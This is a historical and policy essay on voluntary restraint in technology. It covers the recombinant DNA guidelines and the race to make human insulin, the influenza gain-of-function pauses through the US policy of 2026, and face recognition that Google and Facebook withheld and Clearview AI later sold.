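The NIH was stricter about human DNA than the scientists had been. The Asilomar statement had put DNA from primates at the moderate level, as long as the bacteria were weak enough. The NIH guidelines required a P4 laboratory for work with natural human DNA, and almost all P4 laboratories belonged to the military. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) shows how much this mattered to the groups trying to make insulin.

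### Three groups in pursuit of insulin

In the 1970s diabetics injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Three groups set out to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert led one at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another at UCSF. The third was Genentech, a company that Boyer founded in April 1976 with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist. Genentech paid chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to do much of the work.

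Harvard and UCSF both used natural genes. They extracted messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene that a cell uses to make protein, and used an enzyme to copy it into DNA. They practised on rat genes, which did not require P4 containment.

#### San Francisco's uncertified vector

In mid-January 1977 the NIH committee provisionally approved a plasmid called pBR322, which Boyer's laboratory had designed to be safer and easier to use than earlier ones. The news reached UCSF by telephone. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months, immediately started using it to clone the rat insulin gene. He apparently didn't realize that the NIH director still had to certify the plasmid.

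A laboratory meeting on February 4 cleared up the misunderstanding, but the work went on, and by early March Ullrich had confirmed that he had the gene. On March 19, after Rutter had spoken to the deputy director of the NIH, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. The NIH certified an older plasmid, pMB9, on April 18, and Ullrich repeated the cloning with it. On May 23, UCSF announced that it had cloned the insulin gene, without mentioning the first attempt.

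Going by those dates, destroying the clones delayed the group by about eleven weeks. The NIH did not certify pBR322 until July 7, so waiting for the better plasmid would have delayed them by almost six months. Cook-Deegan notes that pBR322 also turned out to be safer than the plasmid Ullrich used to replace it. In this case, obeying the rule slightly increased the risk, though no one had the data to prove that until May.

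Ullrich's group finished the published experiment only three weeks after the NIH certified pMB9, and Yi reports suspicions that the group had not done it as described. A federal judge later questioned the university's account in a patent case. If the suspicions are right, the breach spared UCSF some of the delay the rule should have caused.

#### Harvard's month at Porton Down

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in July 1976 and lifted it the following February. This delayed Gilbert's group at Harvard for about seven months while UCSF was cloning rat insulin.

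The group had other problems besides the moratorium. According to Stern, a graduate student worked on the cloning for months without a rat insulin gene because a colleague could not yet supply one. At the end of 1977, Gilbert replaced the student with Lydia Villa-Komaroff, a more experienced researcher. Within six months the group had bacteria that made and secreted rat insulin, which UCSF had not managed.

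Human insulin was the obvious next step, but it required P4 containment. Biogen, a new company that Gilbert advised, arranged a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. Four of the Harvard researchers went there in the late summer of 1978. After much work, they found that their starting material was contaminated, and they had too little time left to start again. Chira (1978), in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, blamed a contaminated tube. Ullrich had a similar accident when he took his own materials to a laboratory in France, where the rules were slightly looser.

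#### Genentech's synthetic gene

Genentech's chemists assembled a gene for insulin from chemicals rather than extracting one. They knew the order of the building blocks in insulin, so they could work out a DNA sequence that would code for it. Har Gobind Khorana's group at MIT had needed nine years and 24 postdoctoral researchers to synthesize the gene it announced in 1976, but Keiichi Itakura at City of Hope cut the time to weeks.

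The team first tried the method on somatostatin, a simpler hormone, and got bacteria to make it in August 1977. For insulin, they made the molecule's two chains in separate bacteria. Each chain was attached to a large bacterial protein by a chemical link that the team could break. After cutting the chains free, they purified and joined them. They had human insulin on August 24, 1978, and announced it on September 6.

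According to Stern, the NIH guidelines did not cover Genentech's DNA because it was synthetic. Genentech could therefore do its cloning in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco while Gilbert's group was preparing to go to England, even though the end product was the same human hormone.

### How much the rules decided

The simplest explanation for Genentech's win is that Harvard had to follow the rules and Genentech didn't. The rules did hurt Harvard. At home, the group could have replaced its contaminated material and tried again within weeks. Stern thinks that if the work at Porton Down had succeeded, Gilbert might have had human insulin at about the same time as Genentech.

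But he would still have been a long way from a drug. His bacteria were not designed for high yields, and his group had no reliable way to harvest the insulin. Genentech had worked on both problems from the start because its goal was a contract with a drug company. UCSF was further behind. Stern concludes that Ullrich would have finished after Genentech even if everything had gone well in France.

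The choice of method also had little to do with the rules at first. Gilbert and Rutter wanted to know how genes work, and they could learn little about that from a synthetic gene. Rutter called the synthetic route "a chemical challenge, not a biological challenge". Itakura and his colleague Arthur Riggs had worked with synthetic DNA before they had a contract with Genentech. Still, Stern lists avoiding costly regulation among the main features of the company's strategy, so the choice can't be treated as entirely independent of the rules.

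On this evidence, the rules probably took away Harvard's chance of a tie in the laboratory, and the difference in method and aims decided who would sell insulin. By 1978 the guidelines were a condition of federal funding, so the race shows the disadvantage of working under rules attached to funding, not of voluntary restraint. During the voluntary pause of 1974, all the groups stopped the same experiments together, and none is known to have lost ground to a rival who carried on.

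Diabetics probably lost little or nothing, because the winning team was the one the rules barely affected, and most of the wait came after its experiment. Eli Lilly, the main American producer of insulin, signed an agreement with Genentech soon afterwards, then spent years increasing the yield, building plants and testing the product. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in October 1982 after a five-month review. The average for new drugs was 30.5 months, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Human insulin saga* (2022), by a former official who worked on the review.

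### Was the caution worth it?

Nobody is known to have fallen ill from the kind of recombinant organism that the 1974 committee feared. That is weak evidence that the precautions worked, because the organisms might have been harmless anyway. By the late 1970s most biologists had come to think so. They had learned that species exchange genes in nature more often than they had assumed, and tests showed that the weakened bacteria were as safe as their designers had hoped.

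The more distinctive achievement is that the rules changed with the evidence. In his memoir, Fredrickson, who directed the NIH, dates the revision of the guidelines to 1976–78 and their winding down to 1979–81. Unlike many precautions, these mostly did not outlast the fears behind them. The rules loosened so fast that a high-containment laboratory that European biologists had planned in Heidelberg in response to Asilomar was soon obsolete.

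Self-regulation also helped to keep Congress from legislating. Members introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA from 1977 onwards, and in the spring of that year nearly everyone expected one to pass, but none did. Cook-Deegan gives several reasons: the NIH committee was working and had added nonscientists, the first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits, and biologists lobbied hard. A federal law would have been much harder to relax than guidelines.

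There was some luck in this, because when public trust in the scientists mattered most, it depended partly on the public not knowing about the breach. Ullrich destroyed his clones the same month that protesters disrupted a National Academy meeting on recombinant DNA in Washington, but *Science* did not report the breach until September 30. Cook-Deegan thinks earlier news might have led to a stricter law, though an open account of an honest mistake might equally have done no harm.

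The scientists' assurances did not satisfy people who lived near the laboratories either. Cambridge let the research resume only after a citizens' board had met twice a week through the autumn of 1976, and the city then added its own biohazards committee and regular inspections, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Scheffler (2025) argues that such local arrangements around Boston made the commercial biotechnology industry possible there instead of hindering it. Many companies did set up in Cambridge, which at least shows that strict local rules did not drive them away.

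### The view that the danger was imaginary

James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it and campaigned against the rules. Charles Thomas of Harvard, who sat on the committee that wrote the NIH guidelines, called the dangers "imaginary". Thomas still followed the rules, but when an environmental group found that one of his agreements was missing from the NIH's files, the agency put his recombinant DNA grants on hold for five months before clearing him.

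Watson and Thomas were largely right about ordinary gene cloning, which thousands of laboratories now do with few precautions, but they had no way to show it in 1974. The people asking for caution also had little data, but a seven-month pause did little harm compared with releasing a cancer-causing gut bacterium, even if the chance of that was small. The later guidelines are easier to criticize, because the P4 requirement lasted longer and was more burdensome. The safe record of ordinary cloning is also weak evidence about the experiments that Asilomar ruled out, such as putting toxin genes into bacteria. Those could be dangerous if someone did them deliberately.

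Berg did not like to be asked whether he regretted speaking out, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a profile of him.

### What the conference left out

David Baltimore of MIT opened the Asilomar conference by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and the use of gene splicing for weapons. He thought the ethics and politics would obscure the technical question of accidents. The organizers had briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, the MIT biologist whose course had shaped Mertz's views. Signer wanted to talk about eugenics and who should control research, and they did not invite him.

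The narrow agenda helped the participants agree in three and a half days on which experiments needed which precautions. They would probably not have agreed on eugenics. But the narrow agenda also meant that their safeguards dealt only with researchers who wanted to avoid harm. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes a "dark side" of the meeting.

The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development of such weapons, but in the early 1970s it began a large secret programme to improve them with the new genetics. Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization, ran much of it. One aim was to make the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics. This was very close to the first type of experiment that Berg's committee had asked the world to put off. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik,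 who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

The claim that everyone observed the moratorium covers only the laboratories whose work other scientists could see. Scientists enforced the moratorium mainly through peer pressure, which had no effect in a secret military institute.

This doesn't show that the pause helped the Soviet programme. Cohen and Boyer had already published the basic method, and the Soviet government had decided to pursue such weapons before the letter appeared. The Western biologists who paused for seven months were not in a weapons race, because the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. The moratorium was a reasonable way to prevent accidents, but it could do almost nothing about people who intended harm.

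### Fifty years later

Asilomar became the standard example of scientists governing themselves, and it gave influenza researchers a precedent when they paused some of their own work in 2012. Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that Asilomar's legacy is this approach to self-regulation, not the particular rules.

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy gathered 300 people from six continents, twice as many as in 1975, for a four-day meeting at Asilomar. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, an account in the Los Angeles Review of Books, treats deliberate misuse as a central concern, including the risk that states or other groups could turn new biotechnologies into weapons. It also discusses mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things normally use. Nobody has made such an organism, but dozens of leading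 researchers have warned that mirror microbes might cause devastating infections against which people have no defence.

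## Influenza gain-of-function research: a voluntary pause that became a government one

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new property or strengthen an existing one. Much of this work is uncontroversial, such as adapting a flu virus to grow faster for vaccine production. The controversy is about a small part of the field, in which researchers make a germ deadlier, more contagious or able to infect new species. They hope to learn how viruses may evolve and to prepare vaccines and other defences in advance, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do such work, according to an estimate in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024).

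The dispute began with H5N1, a bird flu that was devastating flocks. Few people were known to have caught it, probably from birds, but it had killed more than half of them. It did not spread from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his group had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. The NIH had paid for both studies.

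Fouchier called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. People feared that it would escape by accident and that someone would use the published papers as instructions. A pause in experiments could help only with the first danger, and cutting details from the papers could help only with the second.

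There was also a case for the research. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in wild strains, though not all in the same one. If wild H5N1 was already evolving towards a contagious form, it would be useful to know which mutations to look for.

### The advice to cut the papers, and its reversal

Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could only advise, to review both. In December 2011 the government passed on the board's recommendation that the journals publish the papers without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The journals were willing to do this if someone found a way to get the missing details to scientists who needed them.

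The plan resembled the one Breit's committee ran for fission papers in 1940, except that Fouchier had already told a conference what was possible. Scientists disagreed over whether to withhold the details or publish everything.

In March 2012 the board changed its mind after reviewing revised versions. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Epstein (2025) records both votes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending off his final text, and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

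### Sixty days that lasted a year

By then the experiments had stopped. On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012). They would not do any work that led to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, or experiment with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. All other flu research could continue.

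Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, found only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, the recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s. The flu researchers partly modelled their pause on that moratorium. Berg's committee had admitted uncertainty about the danger, but the flu researchers wrote of a "perceived fear" of an escape and assured the public that their laboratories were secure. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and for governments to decide how to handle it.

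The researchers also wanted to act before a government did. Fouchier acknowledged that he and his colleagues were concerned that a government might stop the research, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said of the pause. Paul Keim, the chair of the biosecurity board, had also promoted the idea.

Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, welcomed the pause but thought it overambitious to expect an international plan in 60 days. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH had sponsored both studies, said that researchers were worried about an open-ended moratorium and that 60 days was a reasonable start.

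Osterholm was right about the timing. A World Health Organization meeting in February recommended a longer pause, and the researchers extended it without setting a new end date. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012) that some countries had met the conditions for safe work and others soon would. The full group and one additional signer declared the pause over on January 23, 2013, a year and three days after it began.

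### What governments did with the year

The most useful work that year was the review of containment rules. In the Netherlands, the commission that advises on genetic modification reviewed Fouchier's laboratory and found that the conditions in its original permit, level 3 containment with extra precautions, were still adequate. Canada's public health agency had decided in January 2012 that H5N1 viruses able to pass efficiently between people needed level 4, the maximum. The year of discussion did not resolve this disagreement.

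An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, said the laboratories had expanded their containment and security. This may be true of some of them, but the Dutch finding was that the old arrangements had been good enough, so better containment is a weak justification for the pause, at least in Rotterdam.

The lasting result was a set of US government policies. In March 2012 the government issued a general policy on research that others could misuse. It required funding agencies to look closely at any project that involved one of 15 dangerous agents and was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. The NIH then drafted stricter rules for H5N1 and discussed them with flu researchers from several countries at a workshop in December. Its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, issued the final rules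 on February 21, 2013.

Under these rules, any project likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals needed approval from the department as well as the agency that wanted to fund it. The project had to meet seven criteria, including that its question mattered a great deal to public health and that there was no safer way to answer it.

Another criterion, which Epstein considers the most important, is that the virus could also arise through natural evolution. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a virus that would never evolve naturally protects nobody, and such a virus could cause an outbreak only by escaping from the laboratory that made it.

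### Who was free to carry on

The signers of the pause were bound only by their word. The NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and other US agencies announced on the first day that they would abide by it, which extended it to anyone who depended on their funding. It did not apply to privately funded laboratories, foreign groups whose leaders had not signed, or military programmes. Few laboratories could do the work, so the signers probably included most of those that mattered. There is no public evidence that any of them broke the pause.

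The closest thing to a test of the pause came from China. Hualan Chen of the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute had signed the 2012 letter. In May 2013 her group reported in *Science* that some laboratory-made hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus could spread through the air between guinea pigs. Robert May, a former president of Britain's Royal Society, called the work irresponsible. Chen's group had reportedly done the experiments before the pause began. If so, she kept her promise, and at least three groups already had this capability when the pause started. Fouchier and Kawaoka had developed it at almost the same time, so the first group had almost no lead even before anyone considered holding back.

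Until January 23, 2013, the researchers' promise and the funders' policy had both held back the work. Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* reported that when the researchers withdrew their promise that day, groups in the Netherlands, Canada and China could start again, but those with US funding had to wait for the government's rules. For the US-funded groups, the pause was no longer voluntary. Fouchier's group resumed in mid-February, a few days before the rules came out, so presumably without US funding. Kawaoka could not resume and said, "It's in their hands."

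### Did the voluntary pause do any good?

Fouchier's laboratory stopped this line of work for a year, as Healthcare in Europe's *Investigating the HFN1 virus* reported. But he and Kawaoka still got credit for the discovery, because both journals published their papers in full during the pause. In that respect they did much better than Berg and Mertz, who postponed their experiment before they had a result. The delay was probably hardest on junior staff, since a year is a large part of a doctorate or a short research contract. Szilard had expected secrecy about fission to have the same effect.

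The researchers put more weight on how halting the work could harm everyone else. Kawaoka argued that "not doing the research is really putting us in danger", since the virus might become contagious in the wild before anyone knew the warning signs. He and Fouchier said further work would help people monitoring wild strains to recognize a dangerous one, and help others choose the right strain for testing vaccines and drugs.

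The one-year pause probably made little difference to surveillance. Surveillance teams could read the main findings from mid-2012. To go further, researchers would have had to test many mutations in many kinds of bird flu, according to Nature's *Freeze on mutant flu research set to thaw*, and that would take many years. The same report quotes Ilaria Capua, an Italian flu researcher who had signed the pause and doubted whether the experiments should continue at all. She asked what would happen if 200 laboratories had such viruses in 20 years. She nevertheless signed the letter that ended the pause, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues). At the press conference, Fouchier presented the signers as unanimous that the benefits outweighed the risks.

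Some critics dismissed the effort as public relations. They pointed out that it restrained only the signers and people who had or wanted US public money, so it could not have done much for safety. The researchers' account partly supports them. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka wrote that the pause was meant to give time to explain the benefits of the work and the precautions already in place, which suggests they had already made up their minds. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted by MDedge, reported a perception that the debate had taken place "largely behind closed doors".

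Other virologists thought the pause was unnecessary. *End of moratorium on influenza H5N1 research* (2013), a post on the virologist's blog virology.ws, calls it ill-conceived and describes it as a way to quell growing concern. Critics on the opposite side had reached nearly the same conclusion, that the researchers were responding to alarm rather than to danger.

They were probably right about the motive but may have undervalued the result. Before 2012 the United States had no general policy on research that could create a pandemic germ, and Epstein traces all the later American rules to the framework drafted during the pause. The government might have written that framework anyway, since it was already worried enough to ask for cuts in the papers. The pause at least kept anyone from expanding the experiments while officials wrote the rules.

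### The funding pause of October 2014

The second pause followed accidents that did not involve Fouchier, Kawaoka or gain-of-function research. In 2014 the US government's leading biological laboratories reported that staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria instead of dead ones, found smallpox vials that should have been destroyed 35 years earlier, and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. If these laboratories made such mistakes, others working with a pandemic virus might make similar ones.

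Scientists formed two opposing groups. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic germs until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be safe, and that its benefits were hard to calculate because results were often unexpected.

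The government sided with the first group. On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals through the air. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The White House also asked researchers already doing such work to stop, which left many unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. This time the leading researchers had argued against a pause. It had no fixed end date and would last until the government adopted a new policy.

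Agency heads could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Francis Collins, then the NIH director, said in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the NIH had since exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Since nearly half the projects turned out to be urgently necessary, the pause was probably too broad at first. But the exemptions limited the damage, and the voluntary pause had no comparable exemptions.

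The promised review was thorough and slow. It included two international symposia and a risk and benefit assessment by a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific. The firm delivered its assessment in April 2016, and the biosecurity board made its recommendations a month later. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), written by two of the firm's staff, then called for basic research on how to prevent laboratory accidents. The request is significant because the two had just tried to estimate the risk, and the argument over the research depended on how often such accidents happen.

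### The 2017 framework and its four cases

The White House issued guidance in January 2017. In December, the health department adopted a matching framework and ended its part of the pause, which had lasted a little over three years. No other department issued such a framework, so the pause technically remained in force for the others.

The new rules no longer depended on a list of viruses. They covered any "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that met both of these conditions after researchers had strengthened it:

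- it was likely to be highly transmissible and to spread uncontrollably among people
- it was likely to be highly virulent and to cause serious illness or death.

The guidance considered only the pathogen that the research would produce, so the starting pathogen could be harmless to humans. It did not cover surveillance or vaccine development. Its eight criteria were much like those of 2013, with two notable changes. The potential benefits now had to justify the risks, and a virus that could not have evolved naturally might still qualify if it was a credible source of a future pandemic.

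By 2024 the department had reviewed only four proposals under this framework. It approved two with changes. Both were projects that had been frozen since 2014, and press reports in 2019 identified them as Kawaoka's and Fouchier's. The department funded only the less risky parts of the third proposal and rejected the fourth.

The review process took three years to design but handled only four cases in seven years, which surprised the people who had helped to write the policy. In a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. If that doesn't explain the difference between the survey and the number of cases, most of the research the framework was written for never reached the reviewers.

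The definition of gain-of-function research became more contentious after the covid pandemic began in Wuhan, where an institute with some NIH funding had been engineering bat coronaviruses. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the NIH had paid for gain-of-function research there, and Fauci denied it. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for work that required review under the 2017 framework. The NIH has said that the viruses in the project it funded were too genetically different from the covid virus to have produced it. Epstein finds no definitive evidence on whether the pandemic started in a laboratory or a market.

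### The executive order of 2025 and the policy of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which superseded a broader policy that the Biden administration had published a year earlier. Under the order, the NIH ended its support for such work in countries of concern and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended support for other such work until a new policy was ready, according to a notice summarized by the University of Maine. The government suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new rules.

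The new policy, dated July 20 (United States Government, 2026), replaced the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It forbids federal funding for the riskiest research, for which earlier rules had required extra review. The ban covers work with any biological agent that could seriously harm society, if the work has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct germ. The ban also covers mirror organisms.

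If a project only might lead to such an outcome, a single independent body must review it first. The researchers must submit a plan to ensure that the outcome never occurs, and if they think it has, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal grants and be ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years.

Private laboratories without federal money are still outside the rules, as they have been since 2012. The government "strongly encourages" them to follow equivalent procedures and warns that not doing so may affect their chances of future federal funding. Binding them would require further legal authority, probably from Congress. Universities that receive federal money must now report any such research that other funders pay for.

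Even people who had wanted stricter rules were uneasy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for tighter control for years, said that agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reported. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was intended to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would hamper the response to future outbreaks. The policy's vagueness is a problem because scientists have to judge in advance, under threat of a five-year penalty, whether an experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and many will choose a safer subject.

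Unlike the recombinant DNA rules, the flu rules have mostly become stricter, from a voluntary 60-day pause to a ban on funding. This is partly because of covid. Reassuring evidence is also much harder to get than it was for gene cloning, because nobody can safely test whether a virus that spreads between ferrets also spreads between people.

NIH announced on July 28, in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that the projects flagged in 2025 would stay paused until it issued its own requirements. The government gave its agencies until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to publish guidance. In August, NIH proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines, which grew out of the 1976 rules, with a biosafety policy covering all biohazards. Public comment on the draft closed on October 19.

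## Face recognition: what Google, Facebook and others declined to sell, and who sold it

At a technology conference on May 31, 2011, Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said of face recognition, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it," as quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then withheld. Google later held back its chatbots too.

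### How a face search engine works

A face search engine uses a photograph of someone to look for other pictures of the same person, and usually links to the web pages where they appear. A user can identify a stranger this way if one of those pages gives the person's name.

The software first finds the face in the photograph and turns it into a list of numbers, known as a face template or faceprint. Engineers train the software on many labelled pictures, until two photographs of one person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. To compare two faces, a and b, the software can then measure the distance between their lists:

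d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

A small d means that the two pictures probably show the same person.

The company also needs a database, which it can build by scraping, that is, by running a program that visits public web pages and copies the pictures. It computes a template for each picture once and stores the template with the page's address. Each search then requires only computing one new template and finding the nearest ones in the database.

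A larger database makes the search more powerful but also more error-prone. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in every ten million pairs of strangers. A search of 500,000 police mugshots would then produce a false match about one time in twenty, but a search of 30 billion pictures would produce about 3,000. Limiting the results to the closest matches helps only if the person is in the database, because otherwise every result is someone else.

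Police sometimes treat a face recognition match as proof. In 2020 officers in Michigan arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting because the software had confused him with a suspect, and held him for nearly thirty hours, according to Hornyak in Literary Review.

### What Google and Facebook built

Google had been cautious about face recognition since at least 2010, when it angered users of its Buzz social network by publishing lists of the people they emailed most. Critics warned that strangers could use face recognition for stalking and fraud. Schmidt promised that anything Google did in the area would be "highly, highly planned, discussed and reviewed", according to ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*.

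Accounts of the withheld product differ. Schmidt later told a university audience in Minnesota that the system could take pictures of a room and identify everyone in it. The Star Tribune reported that it had a 50 percent chance of recognizing a person from a front-on shot if at least 13 pictures of them were on the internet. But a news story reposted by Free Article Hub (2011) describes a feature for Google Goggles, a phone app that recognized buildings and paintings, that would have covered only people who chose to add their photographs. Google may have had both a general system in the laboratory and plans for a milder product based on it. That product would have been much less dangerous than what came later.

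One of Schmidt's reasons was that people could use the technology in a very bad way as well as a very good one. Newser's *Google* (2011) reports that two weeks before the May 31 conference, he said building a face database would cross "the creepy line" and predicted that some other company would do it. IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011) notes that he also worried governments might pass sweeping laws with unintended consequences if face recognition became popular. The influenza researchers who paused their work the following January also hoped to act before a government did.

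Facebook held back less. It used face recognition to suggest which friends a user should tag in a photograph, but did not let users identify strangers. In 2015 and 2016 its engineers built an app that named people when an employee pointed a phone at them, according to Business Insider's *Facebook built a facial recognition app that let employees identify people*. One version could reportedly recognize anyone with a Facebook account if there was enough data. Facebook disputed this, saying in a statement printed in Inquirer's *Unreleased FB app facially recognizes everyone* that the app recognized only employees and those of their friends who had turned face recognition on. The company never released the app.

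### How Clearview AI did it

New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill revealed the existence of Clearview AI in January 2020 and later wrote a book about it. She had expected to find a technical genius behind the company, but she told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Your Face Belongs to Us*, that she learned Facebook and Google "had gotten there first".

Clearview's main developer was Hoan Ton-That, an Australian who had dropped out of college at 19 and moved to the United States in 2007. Before Clearview, he made Facebook quizzes, iPhone games and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people in photographs. He could build a face search engine because face recognition technology had improved so much by about 2017. Some of this improvement came from Facebook and Google users, who had posted pictures of themselves from many angles and often tagged them, which gave researchers labelled faces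 to train on. Hill calls Clearview's breakthrough ethical, not technological, because the company did what others had been unwilling to do.

Clearview launched its app in 2017, according to Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023). The company first tried to sell it to hotels, property companies and billionaires, and had not planned to sell to the police. John Catsimatidis, who owns a New York supermarket chain, tested it on people stealing Häagen-Dazs ice cream. When he saw his daughter in a restaurant with a man, he also used the app on the man, according to WHYY's *Face Recognition and What it Means for Our Privacy*. Then a security executive who was vetting the app for a property company introduced Clearview to his former colleagues at the New York Police Department.

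Clearview offered police officers free trials that required only an email address, and Hill found no rules on which photographs officers could search for. The company did not send its software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that tests face recognition, until years later. By Clearview's count, more than 600 police agencies were using the service by early 2020.

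The database grew from about 3 billion pictures in January 2020, according to Hill's reporting at the time, to 30 billion in 2023. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, a June 2026 Czech article on Clearview and PimEyes, gives a figure of 60 billion faces. These must be pictures, not individuals, since there are only about eight billion people.

PimEyes is a face search engine open to the public. Hill tried it on colleagues at the Times, with their consent. It found a photo of one of them laughing and crying just after a marriage proposal, which the photographer had posted on his Yelp page. Clearview has been more useful to police, but PimEyes comes closer to what Schmidt said he feared, because a stalker can use it as easily as a detective can.

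### The time to imitation

About six years passed between Schmidt's announcement and Clearview's app. Google's restraint does not explain the whole delay, because a small company probably could not have built such a tool in 2011. Google's system that year failed half the time even with 13 pictures and a good shot, while Clearview claimed about 99 percent accuracy and, according to police officers, could handle hats, glasses and faces turned away from the camera. Facebook had an internal app in 2015–16, when the technology was much better, and Clearview had a similar one only one or two years later.

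The delay also varied by user. Investors and billionaires had the app before most police officers did, and police officers had it before the public knew it existed. The public could use PimEyes by the time Hill's book came out in 2023, about twelve years after Schmidt's announcement. People who use only Google's or Meta's own products have waited longest. In July 2026 Meta, Facebook's parent company, was still considering whether to put face identification in its glasses.

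### The promises of June 2020

In June 2020, five months after Hill's article on Clearview, IBM left the face recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to US police but not to other customers.

Google had kept face search from the general public, whereas Amazon and Microsoft were now promising to keep face recognition from police. Police could still use the technology, because hundreds of agencies already had Clearview and many had searched mugshots with other software since the early 2000s. Any department that went to Clearview instead of Amazon or Microsoft got a much bigger database and a less cautious supplier.

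Clearview's prices suggest that the large companies gave up little money from local police. Tuscaloosa, Alabama, agreed to pay $16,500, $22,500 and $28,500 over three years, according to 商傳媒's *Clearview AI人臉辨識擴及美哥執法機關 哥國四年砸174萬美元引發隱私疑慮* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. If 600 agencies each paid $22,500 a year, the total would be $13.5 million, very little for a company the size of Amazon or Microsoft. Some customers pay more. The criminal investigation arm of the US tax service subscribed for $63,000 in March 2026, and Colombian agencies spent about $1.74 million over four years. Still, refusing this business was a way to avoid blame for wrongful arrests while losing little revenue.

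A face search engine for the public might have earned much more, but the legal risk was much larger. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get people's consent before using their faceprints, or pay up to $5,000. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over its photo tagging, which only suggested the names of friends. In 2021 it phased out the tagging feature, as C4DT's *Book Review* notes, and deleted the face templates behind it. The EFF, a digital rights group, argues that Facebook stopped only because of the legal and financial consequences. The size of the settlement makes this plausible and suggests that, in Illinois, holding the technology back cost less than releasing it.

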